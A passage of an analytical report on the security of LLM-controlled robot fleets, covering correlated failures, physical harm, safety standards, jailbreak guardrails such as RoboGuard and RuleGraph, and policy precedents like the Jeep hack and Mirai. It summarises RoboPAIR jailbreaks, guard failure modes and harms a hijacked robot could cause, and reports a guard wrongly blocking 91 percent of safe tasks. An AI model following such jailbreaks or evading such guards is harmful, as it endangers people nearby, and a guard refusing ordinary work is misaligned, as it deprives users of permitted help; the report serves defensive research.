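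Multiplying the shares works only if each one applies to the robots left by the previous step. Suppose language-based models control half of all 8,400 robots, and all of those robots need the cloud to work. All 4,200 would then be connected, and the estimate would rise to 2,520. Treating the 80 percent and the 50 percent as unrelated would wrongly exclude some of these robots.

The starting number covers one maker over half a year. Applying the same shares to the 20,000 humanoids AGIBOT had produced by September would give 4,800. Applying them to all humanoids worldwide would make less sense because robots from different makers seldom run the same version, although some may share a base model and some of its weaknesses.

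The number of robots at risk also depends on the attack. An intruder who controlled AGIBOT's update service would put all 6,720 connected robots in the starting case at risk, even if they ran different versions or had no language-based model. That is over three times the 2,016 robots exposed to a jailbreak. An attacker with only a jailbreak would still have to deliver it. If the attacker could speak or show a sign to 1 percent of the 2,016, about 20 robots would receive the attack, and some might refuse to comply.

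### What correlation changes

In the earlier example, each of 10,000 robots had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised in a given year. An average of ten were compromised each year whether they failed independently or all together, but the two cases differed in variance, which measures how widely the yearly number spreads around its average.

Let N be the number of robots and p each one's chance of compromise. A single robot contributes p(1 − p) to the variance. Each ordered pair of different robots contributes a further ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their failures. There are N robots and N(N − 1) such pairs, so

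variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is easier to interpret because it is measured in robots. With N = 10,000 and p = 0.001, the formula gives the following values.

| Correlation between any two robots (ρ) | Average per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 (all fail together) | 10 | 316 |

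In the last row, either none of the robots are compromised or all 10,000 are. The third row may be the most instructive, because it shows how much even a correlation of 0.1 matters. If one robot is compromised, the chance that any other particular robot is compromised that year rises from 0.1 percent to about 10 percent. The bracket in the formula is then about 1,001, so nearly all the variance comes from the correlation between pairs of robots.

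Even fleets with the same average losses and standard deviation can have very different worst cases. In one fleet of about 10,000 robots, a shared flaw might cause about 1,000 to fail roughly once a century, with no failures in other years. In another fleet of the same size, about nine robots might fail independently in an ordinary year, but the whole fleet would fail once in 10,000 years. Both fleets lose ten robots a year on average, with a correlation of about 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 100. An operator might survive the first disaster with spare machines, but would need a way to work without robots to survive the second.

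A period without failures can't rule out either pattern. Even with the once-a-century flaw, there is about an 82 percent chance of twenty years without trouble. Nobody has run a large fleet of language-controlled humanoids for even a few years, so we don't know how correlated their failures would be. Better evidence comes from examining the accounts, update keys, models and services the robots share.

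The exposure estimate can give a rough value for the average correlation. In its starting case, 24 percent of the 8,400 robots, or 2,016, are connected, language-controlled and on the same version. Suppose that any two of these robots have a correlation of 0.5 and that all other pairs have none. The average correlation across the fleet would be only about 0.03. If each robot still had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised in a given year, the yearly average would be 8.4 compromised robots, with a standard deviation of about 45, compared with 3 if there were no correlation. The fleet's bad years would come mostly from the shared risk, even though it would affect only about a quarter of the robots.

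Fleet growth makes independent failures easier to plan for, but not correlated ones. With a million robots and the same one-in-a-thousand chance, an insurer would expect 1,000 compromises a year. If they were independent, the standard deviation would be about 32, small enough for the insurer to set a price with confidence. At a correlation of 0.1, it would be about 10,000, or ten times the average, and insuring more robots of the same kind would barely reduce that ratio.

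Dividing the fleet would limit how many robots could fail together. If the owner split the original 10,000 robots into ten groups of 1,000 that shared no cause of failure, a single cause could reach at most 1,000 robots. The standard deviation for the whole fleet would fall from 100 to about 32, even if the correlation inside each group stayed at 0.1. The groups would need separate credentials and update keys. They would also need models that did not fail on the same inputs, to protect against a common jailbreak. Separate credentials mostly require good administration. Ten models that fail differently would cost far more, and the owner would have to test all ten after every update.

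## What a hijacked robot could physically do

A few dozen hijacked humanoids in a hospital might injure many more people than ten thousand hijacked robot vacuums, which would seriously invade people's privacy but could injure very few of them. Li and colleagues describe a general pattern in which each ability that makers add to a robot also gives an attacker something to misuse.

### Four robots compared

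A robot's kinetic energy, E = ½mv², gives a rough idea of how hard it would hit someone. Halving its speed removes three-quarters of that energy.

| Robot | Mass | Speed | Energy | What it can carry | Who is usually nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | about 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | 0.2 joules | Nothing | Residents, children, pets |
| Amazon's Hercules, carrying a full shelf | over 567 kg | 1.2 m/s | over 400 joules | 567 kg | Nobody, while the barriers hold |
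| Figure 03, in a factory | 61 kg | 1.2 m/s | 44 joules | 20 kg | Workers, at some sites |
| 1X's NEO, in a home | 30 kg | 1.2 m/s | 22 joules | 25 kg | Residents, children, visitors |

The loads for the last three robots and the masses of the two humanoids come from their makers. Figure also lists the Figure 03's speed as 1.2 metres a second, which is also used for Hercules and NEO so that those rows differ only in mass. The vacuum's figures are typical values.

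Hercules would hit hardest by far, but Amazon keeps people off the floor where it works. Such barriers stop protecting people when they have to go inside. A study from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and many happened during maintenance. An attacker who could restart a machine while a technician worked on it would be especially dangerous, unless the technician had already cut its power.

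Even a robot vacuum can hurt someone lying on the floor. In 2015, one in South Korea caught a woman's hair while she slept, and firefighters freed her.

Few public reports describe humanoids injuring people, but few humanoids have worked close to people for long. More are starting to do so, as Koetsier (2026) notes in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*. In November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety sued the company, alleging that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure disputed his account.

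NEO is much lighter than a Figure 03, but it works among knives, kettles and stoves. 1X said at NEO's launch that the robot would at first avoid anything hot, heavy or sharp. If only the language model enforces that rule, a jailbreak might bypass it. A robot needs little strength to turn on an oven, leave a towel on top and walk away, so starting a fire may be the worst thing a weak household robot could do.

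### Limits that work without the language model

Feng and colleagues call the physical layer of a robot, meaning its sensors, motors and power supply, the last line of defence against physical harm. In many industrial robots, a safety-rated controller monitors this layer, using its own trusted signals for speed, position and force, and can stop the motors regardless of the planner's commands. The controller often has two channels that check each other, and it stops the robot if their results differ.

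ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, lists how much force, pressure and energy different parts of the body can tolerate. For a slow squeeze against the chest or hand, the limit is 140 newtons. Holding up a 15-kilogram box takes about 147 newtons, so a robot strong enough for useful lifting can probably exceed the limit. Permanently capping the robot's strength at that limit would make it useless for such work. The cap therefore has to tighten when a person is close, so the safety controller needs a reliable way to detect people.

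Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that China's first national standards for humanoids recommend that the robots be able to move loads of 15 kilograms or more and walk at 1 metre a second or faster on a flat floor. But they also recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people, at which a Figure 03 would carry about 8 joules of kinetic energy instead of 44. The standards take effect on 1 April 2027.

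Another approach is to keep the robot far enough away that it can always stop in time. The distance it needs is roughly

S = h(r + s) + vr + b

Here h is the speed at which a person might approach, v is the robot's speed, r is its reaction time, s is its stopping time, and b is its braking distance. Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second and the robot moves at 1.2. If the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes steadily to a stop in 0.5, it needs about 1.7 metres between them to stop before contact. If it takes two seconds to stop in a stable stance, it needs about 5 metres, which is longer than many kitchens.

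A control barrier function makes the slowdown gradual. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, explains that these functions change a movement command only as much as needed to keep the robot within a safe set of states. For example, an engineer could set a minimum gap of half a metre and limit the robot's approach speed, in metres a second, to the number of metres left before it reaches that gap. The robot could then approach at 1 metre a second from 1.5 metres away, but at only 0.2 metres a second from 0.7 metres away.

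Engineers have mostly designed limits like these to guard against accidents rather than attacks. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity. A controller that almost never fails by chance may still accept a false reading from an attacker.

### Why cutting the power is not enough

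An emergency stop on a factory arm can cut power to the motors immediately, after which brakes hold the arm still, or it can bring the arm to a controlled stop and then cut power. Either way, the machine usually stays standing where it was.

A humanoid stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. If the centre of mass of a 61-kilogram robot drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 480 joules, roughly 11 times its kinetic energy at walking speed. The robot might land on a child or drop a pan of hot oil. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that is helping to draft the new rules, identifies this loss of stability as a particular challenge for designers.

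It is safer for the robot to stop walking, put down what it is holding and lower itself to the floor before switching off. This takes time and requires working legs and balance software, so an intruder who controls the balance computer might prevent it. A maker could run the sequence on a separate protected controller, or fit joints that fold slowly without power, though this would add weight and parts. A wheeled robot avoids much of the difficulty if its base is wide and heavy enough to keep it upright without power.

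*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) advises factories to define approved exit states, so that a robot responds correctly when someone withdraws its authorisation to act. Fleets need the same planning. A maker that discovered an intruder might want to stop 10,000 humanoids immediately. If 1 percent were on stairs or helping somebody stand up, simply cutting the power would put about 100 people or robots at risk of a fall, and could do more physical damage than the attack.

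### What the safety standards cover

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers the whole installation, including tools and barriers. The standard requires makers and installers to assess the hazards, provide emergency and protective stops, and make safety functions reliable enough for the risk. Where people share the workspace, the installation must control the robot's speed and its distance from them, or limit its force. The current edition, from 2025, also addresses cybersecurity where it affects safety.

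These rules do not fully cover walking factory robots. BSI, the British standards body, explained in a proposal that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial settings. ISO's working draft for other industrial mobile robots also excludes actively balanced ones.

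The planned remedy is ISO 25785-1, which Novanta says has been in drafting since July 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* says the standard will set safety requirements for self-balancing industrial robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms, including on uneven ground. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so experts can still change the requirements. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that when a trade magazine reviewed five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots, none had been published.

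Publication would still leave homes uncovered. A revision of ISO 13482 will cover service robots in personal and commercial settings, but that revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), was still a draft after its consultation closed. NEO's owners may therefore have a humanoid at home before any international standard designed with such machines in mind is finished. That leaves buyers more dependent on the maker's own tests, though it does not make the robot unlawful or unsafe.

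### RoboGuard

Force and speed limits don't stop a slow, gentle robot from blocking a fire exit. To catch that, engineers can put a check between the planner and the motors that evaluates the plan against the robot's surroundings. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, RoboGuard. Several of the people who built it had previously worked on RoboPAIR.

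It works in four steps.

1. Before the robot starts work, an engineer gives RoboGuard a description of the robot's functions and some general rules. The experiments used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. As the robot works, RoboGuard receives a map of places, objects and people.
3. A second language model reads the map and turns the general rules into specific ones, such as "never go to region 3" while somebody is standing there. It never sees the user's request, so an attacker cannot argue with it directly.
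4. A conventional program compares the plan with those rules. If the plan breaks one, the program replaces it with a safe alternative.

The specific rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen during a sequence of actions. RoboGuard combines them as φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, so the plan must satisfy every rule. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the last step always produces a plan that obeys φ, but they don't prove that the language model wrote the right rules.

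The researchers used ten wordings of each of the seven harmful tasks from the RoboPAIR experiments and tried every wording in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack. The percentages below are attack success rates.

| Attack in simulation | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed wrapper around the request | 82.3% | 0.9% |
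| RoboPAIR, aimed at the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted using the guard's rules and map | Not applicable | 5.2% |

On a real Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials without the guard and in none with it. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks with the guard on. But with only 35 trials, the true success rate against the guard could be about 8 percent.

RoboGuard depends heavily on its map. In one real-world trial, the attacker told the robot to find and hit someone, but the map contained no people. RoboGuard let the robot explore, then blocked the collision once the robot found a person. It could not have done so if the robot had not recognised the person.

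### How newer checks compare

In October 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Renmin University tested RoboGuard and five other checks on the same simulated household robot, which used GPT-4o as its planner. Their paper, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, used five attack methods and 300 harmful instructions involving hazards such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. The table shows five of the six checks.

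| Check | Harm achieved under attack | Time for safe tasks, compared with no check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 1 |
| AgentSpec: fixed written rules, applied to each action | 35.6% | 1.03 |
| RoboGuard | 23.9% | 2.77 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision: a trained classifier, reading only the instruction | 20.1% | About 1 |
| MADRA: several language models debate the instruction | 13.4% | 2.67 |
| RoboSafe: a language model checks each action | 5.8% | 4.45 |

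RoboSafe looks best apart from its effect on ordinary work, which is bad enough that a hospital would soon switch it off. It wrongly stopped 91 percent of safe tasks, compared with about 3 percent for AgentSpec and Llama Guard. The robot completed only 11 percent of safe tasks with RoboSafe and 65 percent without a check.

RoboGuard did much worse here than in its makers' tests, probably because a kitchen contains more kinds of hazard than a robot encounters when it mainly drives around and inspects things. Its result is also hard to interpret. RoboGuard never intervened in 82 percent of the harmful runs, so it could have prevented harm in at most 18 percent of them, yet harm fell by about 24 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to RoboGuard making the robot replan, but that is also an intervention, so some of the drop must have another cause, such as variation between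 runs.

Giving Llama Guard the camera image as well as the text raised the rate of harm from 20.1 to 28.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary-looking room distracts the model from a dangerous instruction. This classifier used the image poorly, though more information about the surroundings should help in principle.

In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) found that every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in their tests did so because the guard's model had written a wrong rule. When asked about an oven running with its door open, the model wrote a rule against switching the oven off, which the conventional program then enforced correctly.

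Their own system, RuleGraph, splits an instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones and plans the rest. It first plans around each safety rule separately, then merges the plans and checks them again. The judge does not receive the planner's justification, so a persuasive explanation cannot get a bad plan approved.

On RoboGuard's 70 harmful requests, attacks succeeded 5.7 percent of the time against RoboGuard and never against RuleGraph. When the attacker could study each guard's decisions, the success rate rose to 10 percent against RoboGuard and stayed at zero against RuleGraph. RuleGraph also stopped every attack in 97 long instructions, most of which mixed harmful and legitimate work, and handled 84 percent of them correctly, compared with 16 percent for RoboGuard. In a separate test, it completed all 40 purely safe instructions. These are excellent results for plans, but the researchers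 did not run the plans on a real robot, where so many rounds of planning and checking could be too slow.

### When the guard fails with the planner

Most of these checks rely on language models. Gong and colleagues object that such a guard may be "jointly vulnerable" with the planner, because one jailbreak or injected instruction might fool both. If each fails on one request in ten, one request in 100 gets past both when the failures are independent, but one in ten gets past when both fail on the same requests.

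RoboGuard is a useful test of this objection because its planner and guard both ran on GPT-4o. RoboPAIR fooled the planner in more than nine trials out of ten but rarely got past the guard, so hiding the user's words from the guard evidently helped a great deal. But every attack came through the user's request. A misleading sign or a false object label could reach the guard through its map, and Ravichandran and colleagues concede that a badly corrupted map would cause safety failures. The objection is therefore weaker for spoken jailbreaks than for attacks on what the robot sees.

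Gong and colleagues recommend monitors that fail in different ways from the model they watch. Fixed rules are an obvious candidate because no prompt can override them. But they miss whatever their author did not anticipate. A rule against striking people, for example, does not stop a robot from leaving a gas tap open. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the rule-based system AgentSpec prevented only about a quarter of the harm. Ma and colleagues add that checking an action once before the robot performs it is not enough, because the action's safety depends on the physical situation. Rules and language models would probably work better together than alone, with fixed limits on force and speed as a backstop for both.

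A hijacked robot could cause harm while following every safety rule, for example by delivering medicine to the wrong ward on a stranger's orders. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a check that tests whether an action is authorised as well as safe. The check rejected every unauthorised action in small live experiments, but its developers have not yet tested it on a large scale.

### Harm without violence

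The easiest way for a hijacked fleet to harm people may be to obstruct them rather than hit them. A delivery robot can block an exit by standing still, and a force limit does not prevent that. In an evacuation, one robot in a narrow corridor could do more harm than its modest strength suggests.

Spying is easier still, because household robots already carry cameras, microphones and maps. Even a robot without a microphone can pick up sound. Gong and colleagues describe LidarPhone, an experiment in which Sami and colleagues used a robot vacuum's laser distance sensor to detect tiny vibrations in nearby objects, from which they could infer spoken digits and what was playing in the room. The attack needed the sensor's raw readings. An intruder could take these from the robot's computer, but a jailbreaker would seldom get them from its language model.

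Losing a fleet can also hurt people who never come near a hijacked robot. Suppose a hospital has 40 delivery robots that each make 25 trips a day, and it withdraws them all for two weeks after someone jailbreaks one. Staff would have to make 14,000 extra trips. At ten minutes each, that is about 2,300 hours of work, and some of that time would be taken from patient care.

The next table separates what a jailbreak alone could do from what usually needs more access, assuming the robot can already perform the relevant movements.

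| Harm | Could a jailbreak alone cause it? | What else an attacker may need |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an exit | Yes | Nothing |
| Starting a fire with a stove | Yes, if the robot can operate one | Nothing |
| Hitting or cutting someone | Sometimes, within the robot's fixed limits | Control of the safety system to exceed them |
| Watching a home from far away | Only if the model can send images out | Otherwise a stolen account or control of the computer |
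| Listening through a laser sensor | No, in most designs | The sensor's raw data |
| Preventing a controlled stop | Only if the model can disable it | Otherwise control of the balance or safety computer |
| Forcing an owner to withdraw a fleet | Yes, if the owner cannot rule out the same fault elsewhere | Nothing |

A maker can prevent jailbreaks from causing some of these harms by removing permissions the model does not need, such as the Go2 model's ability to switch off obstacle avoidance.

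## Whether to act before the fleets are large

Removing a permission that a robot's model does not need takes almost no effort while engineers are still designing the robot. Other precautions take more, and makers and governments have to decide how many to take against a mass attack that nobody has yet carried out. Researchers gave similar warnings about cars and about connected devices such as cameras and routers. Criminals took over hundreds of thousands of these devices but have mostly left cars alone.

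### The Jeep that researchers hijacked from a living room

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of Miller's own Jeep Cherokee over a mobile phone network. As Miller recalls in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (2019), they could have done the same to any of 1.4 million vehicles in the United States, provided it was switched on. They got in through the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen. A gateway chip should have kept that computer from sending commands to the steering and brakes, but they reprogrammed the chip, which accepted new software without checking who had written it. The pair attacked the Jeep hundreds of times, and it never alerted its maker.

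The attack became public on 21 July. By 23 July Fiat Chrysler had blocked the connection inside the mobile network, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). Owners did not have to do anything. The company then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles for a software update, reportedly under government pressure (Matthews, *Jeep Hack*, 2015). The recall included pickups and sports cars as well as Jeeps because they all used the same Uconnect system. FCA's *Important Safety Recall*, the company's letter to owners, classed the risk of unauthorised access as a safety defect, the legal category that also covers faulty brakes.

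No mass hijacking of cars followed. In *Research Only?*, the computer scientist Stefan Savage finds "little evidence" of similar attacks by criminals, although researchers have remotely taken over several ordinary passenger cars. Auto Express' *Is car hacking real?* mentions an isolated incident in 2015, when hackers made a Jeep Cherokee veer off an American road. The hackers were almost certainly Miller and Valasek themselves.

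### Why criminals left the cars alone

A quiet decade could mean that the warning was wrong, that makers heeded it, or that attackers had nothing to gain. Quiet is likely under all three explanations, so it does little to show which is right, and other evidence is needed. Suppose somebody in 2015 thought the three equally likely, and put the chance of ten quiet years at 95 percent if the warning was wrong, 80 percent if makers heeded it and 90 percent if attackers lacked a motive. After ten quiet years, the probabilities of the three explanations would be about 36, 30 and 34 percent.

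The warning was not wrong about the technology. Miller and Valasek controlled a real car, and Fiat Chrysler accepted that others were at risk.

Carmakers and regulators did respond. UC San Diego Center for Networked Systems' *2025 USENIX Security Test of Time Award* credits research from 2011 with pushing General Motors to expand its security staff from a few experts to more than 100, and with prompting the US road safety agency to open a testing laboratory. The centre is praising its own university's work, but the hiring was real. By the time of Miller and Valasek's *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* (2025), both men worked for General Motors. Since 2022 a United Nations regulation, R155, has required a structured approach to cybersecurity in new vehicles.

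Better security still doesn't seem to explain most of the lack of attacks. Seven years passed between the Jeep attack and R155, and millions of older cars stayed on the road throughout. In 2019 Miller could not find out how many carmakers had added the check that his Jeep lacked. If defences had been the main obstacle, we would expect criminals to have attacked the cars without them.

Thieves do attack car electronics when they can drive away with the car. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) describes thieves who reach a vehicle's internal wiring through the headlights and send false messages that imitate a genuine key. Criminals also attack car companies, and in 2025 ransomware shut down Jaguar Land Rover's production for about six weeks. But the security engineer Paul Wooderson told Auto Express that crashing a stranger's car earns nothing. Lack of motive is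 therefore probably the main explanation, though the difficulty of the work also contributes. Miller was disappointed that so few other researchers had taken up the work.

Neither obstacle is permanent. AI agents have already reduced the skill needed, as the robotic lawnmower tests showed. The motive could change when one company runs many vehicles from a central system, because a criminal who stops them all can demand a ransom. Auto Express argues that criminal gangs would have an incentive to attack a driverless fleet because a full shutdown would be costly, and a warehouse that depends on robots could attract them for the same reason.

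### Mirai and the passwords nobody changed

The warnings about connected devices began at least seven years before the large attack. In 2009 researchers at Columbia University wrote that someone could build a large botnet from such devices alone, according to Softpedia's *Six Million Vulnerable Embedded Network Devices Connected to the Internet*. The following year *A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices*, by Cui and Stolfo, reported a scan of more than 3 billion internet addresses. The scan found 540,435 routers, cameras, printers and other devices that still accepted the factory password, about 14 percent of those tested. Cui and Stolfo tracked about 102,000 of these devices for four months, and more than 96 percent were still vulnerable at the end.

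An anonymous researcher then did what the Columbia team had described. SecurityWeek's *Security Researcher Built Sketchy 420k Node Botnet to Conduct “Internet Census”* reports that the researcher took control of 420,000 devices through empty or default passwords and used them to survey the internet.

Criminals did the same in 2016 with a program called Mirai, which tried 64 common combinations of username and password. *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* (Bursztein) traces its start to 1 August. The number of infected devices doubled every 76 minutes at first, reached 65,000 by the end of the first day and peaked at more than 600,000. On 21 October an attack by these devices overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and cut many people off from Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) concludes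 that beginners' techniques had been enough to threaten some of the best-defended targets on the internet.

Mirai's users had clear motives. Bursztein thinks the attack on Dyn came out of a feud between people who ran or played online games. One man later admitted taking $10,000 from an internet provider in Liberia to disrupt a competitor. He also released a version of Mirai that knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline, though he had meant to use them without being noticed.

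That accident matters for robots because a humanoid contains a computer with an internet connection, which is all that a botnet operator wants. The operator may not know or care that the computer is in a robot. Badly written software that does little physical harm when it freezes a router could make a robot fall while it is carrying something down a flight of stairs.

### How far the two cases apply to robots

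In both the RoboPAIR and Jeep attacks, researchers made a real machine do something dangerous. RoboPAIR had much less reach because Robey and colleagues had to speak or type to each robot, while Miller and Valasek could choose any of 1.4 million vehicles.

The work on Shark vacuums is the closer parallel to Cui and Stolfo's Columbia scan. In that work, a researcher counted hundreds of thousands of machines that seemed to have the same exposed feature. Such a count gives better warning of a mass attack than a dramatic demonstration on one machine, because it shows that the targets exist and that an attacker can reach them. The Columbia total was close to Mirai's peak six years later, though this was partly a coincidence, since many of the infected devices were newer.

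Both precedents involved ordinary security flaws, so they provide little direct evidence about whether criminals will use jailbreaks. They are also famous cases, and nobody keeps a complete list of alarming demonstrations that led to nothing, so it is impossible to calculate how often such warnings come true. The cases do give a reason to ask who would profit from an attack on robots. Spies, extortionists and botnet operators all have possible motives, but a stolen account would suit each of them better than a jailbreak that works on one robot at a time.

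### The case for acting early

Miller believes that if the gateway chip had checked its new software, he and Valasek would probably have got no further than the dashboard. Makers already knew how to build that check, and would have paid for it once, during design, instead of recalling 1.4 million vehicles.

Suppliers and contracts make late changes harder. Another company made the Jeep's head unit, and Fiat Chrysler had put related systems into many vehicle models. A robot maker that buys its radio module, motor controller and base model from three companies may need all three to cooperate before it can repair a fault. A hospital that leases 40 robots for five years without a right to security updates or early exit has little leverage if a researcher finds a flaw in the second year.

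If shipments keep growing by about 70 percent a year, as Smart Analytics Global's forecast implies, the number of robots already sold will grow at about the same rate. Waiting two years would then nearly triple the number needing repair. The Columbia figures suggest how badly such repairs can go when they depend on owners.

The strongest reason for governments to act, rather than leave security to makers, is that the people harmed may not be the customers. Many owners of the cameras used to attack Dyn probably never noticed. They had no reason to pay more for a secure camera, and makers had little reason to offer one. A robot that injures a visitor or blocks a neighbour's fire exit creates the same problem.

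Perlo and colleagues add that engineers tend to develop technical remedies after a need has been demonstrated, so the remedies may arrive only after the risks have appeared at scale. This is an argument for funding safety research early, whatever one thinks of early regulation.

### The case for waiting

The models in robots change every few months, and the attacks change with them. If a government had legislated in 2024 with RoboPAIR in mind, it might have required makers to check every plan before the robot carries it out. That rule would work for a planner, but the makers of a VLA that produces no readable plan would have had to add a pointless component or ask for an exemption.

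The EU already has rules that fit together badly. Perlo and colleagues point out that its Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data about a machine's safety decisions for a year, while the AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. A maker can satisfy both by keeping everything for a year. A third law with its own period would make things worse, as would rules that conflict over something harder to reconcile than a retention period.

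Early rules can also hold back useful machines. Perlo and colleagues warn that strict product liability might deter makers while courts are still working out who is responsible for an autonomous robot. They also accept that regulation may be unnecessary where customers reward safety, as some reward Apple for privacy. Limited batteries and clumsy hardware, they acknowledge, give designers more time. But they respond that competition may push makers to ship first and fix problems later.

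These objections are persuasive against rules that name a particular model, attack or defence, but much weaker against basic security requirements. A ban on shared default passwords would have been as useful in 2010 as in 2016, because it did not depend on how cameras would develop. Requirements for separate credentials, signed updates and a stop that the model can't override should likewise remain useful as robots change.

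### When precautions pay

A simple calculation separates cheap precautions from costly ones. Suppose a maker has 100,000 robots and is considering two packages.

- **The basic package** gives each robot its own credentials, checks updates properly and limits what one account can do. It costs $20 a robot, or $2 million, and halves the chance of a mass compromise.
- **The full package** adds extra sensors, a separate safety computer and lengthy outside testing. It costs $500 a robot, or $50 million, and cuts the chance by 90 percent.

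The expected benefit is the chance of a compromise over the fleet's whole working life, multiplied by the loss and by the share of the risk that the package removes. The table shows that benefit minus the cost, and every figure is an assumption.

| Chance of a mass compromise without precautions | Loss if it happens | Basic package | Full package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 million | −$1 million | −$48 million |
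| 5% | $200 million | +$3 million | −$41 million |
| 20% | $200 million | +$18 million | −$14 million |
| 5% | $2 billion | +$48 million | +$40 million |
| 20% | $2 billion | +$198 million | +$310 million |

A loss of $200 million is $2,000 a robot, roughly what a maker might spend to withdraw, clean and return each one. At that loss, the basic package pays for itself if the chance of a compromise is above 2 percent. The full package is better than nothing if the chance is above about 28 percent, and better than the basic package if it is above 60 percent.

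An attack on a fleet strong enough to injure many people might cause a loss of $2 billion. The full package is then a better choice than the basic one once the chance of an attack passes 6 percent. So a maker of robot vacuums could reasonably reject precautions that a maker of hospital humanoids ought to buy, even if both faced the same chance of an attack.

Timing also changes the result. If the maker sold the robots first and had to pay $200 each to add the basic package later, the cost would rise to $20 million. At the smaller loss, the package would then be worth adding only if the chance of a compromise were above 20 percent, instead of 2 percent. But waiting can make the full package easier to justify. If better technology cut its price to $100 a robot, the chance needed to justify it over doing nothing would fall from 28 percent to less than 6 percent.

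Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent should therefore both buy the basic package. They would have to settle their disagreement about the forecast only when deciding whether to buy the full one. The calculation leaves out harm to outsiders unless the maker has to pay for it, and making the maker pay is one purpose of liability law.

### What each side asks for

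Perlo and colleagues want governments to require that robots pass safety evaluations before the public can use them. Each type of robot would come with a document stating how its developers trained the model, how the robot scored in safety tests and where it should operate. Requirements would depend on the risk, so a toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine, and auditors would check the makers. The tests could cover ordinary cybersecurity and resistance to jailbreaks.

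One difficulty is finding someone to do the testing. Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect laboratories that now examine materials and locks to evaluate a robot's judgement, and suggest a national laboratory or private testers instead. A maker may also replace the model soon after it passes, so testers would have to decide which updates need a new examination. Examining every update could delay a security fix by weeks, but without any new examinations the certificate would soon refer to software that the robot no longer ran.

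Perlo and colleagues also want robots to carry a "black box" that records what the sensors detected, and if possible the robot's reasoning, in the minutes before an accident. The Jeep attack left almost no forensic trace for investigators to use. But Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that a recorder in somebody's home also gives an intruder more to steal. They want the law to specify in advance who is liable. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for driverless cars, usually by holding the manufacturer or fleet operator responsible in place of the driver. Perlo and colleagues suggest that a maker might also be liable for failing to offer a safety update.

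Recorded Future addresses buyers instead of legislators. It wants them to ask what data a robot collects, where the data goes, how the maker delivers updates and whether robots share built-in keys. A vague answer should count against the purchase. Buyers should also keep a list of known flaws in their robots and write a plan for "emergency robot removal" that includes the cost of working without the machines. They can do all of this now, without a new law. A large hospital group may get useful answers, but a family buying one humanoid probably won't.

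People who put ordinary product security first expect attackers to choose the easiest route to many machines. An expert quoted in The Edge Singapore is more worried about stolen credentials, management platforms, cloud services and updates than about an attack on a single robot. Computer Weekly reports the same expectation. After Mirai, Bursztein recommended abolishing default passwords, making automatic updates compulsory and limiting repeated login attempts. Miller likewise thought that securing cars required only careful use of existing security ideas.

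The ordinary measures closely match the basic package, and Recorded Future's questions would help buyers check whether a maker has taken them. Compulsory certification is the expensive and disputed part. It makes most sense for strong robots that work near people, and least for machines that could do little harm even if an attacker controlled them all.

### What the law already requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes much of the ordinary-security programme a legal requirement. It applies to "products with digital elements". The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives baby monitors and smartwatches as examples, and a typical connected robot also fits the Act's description.

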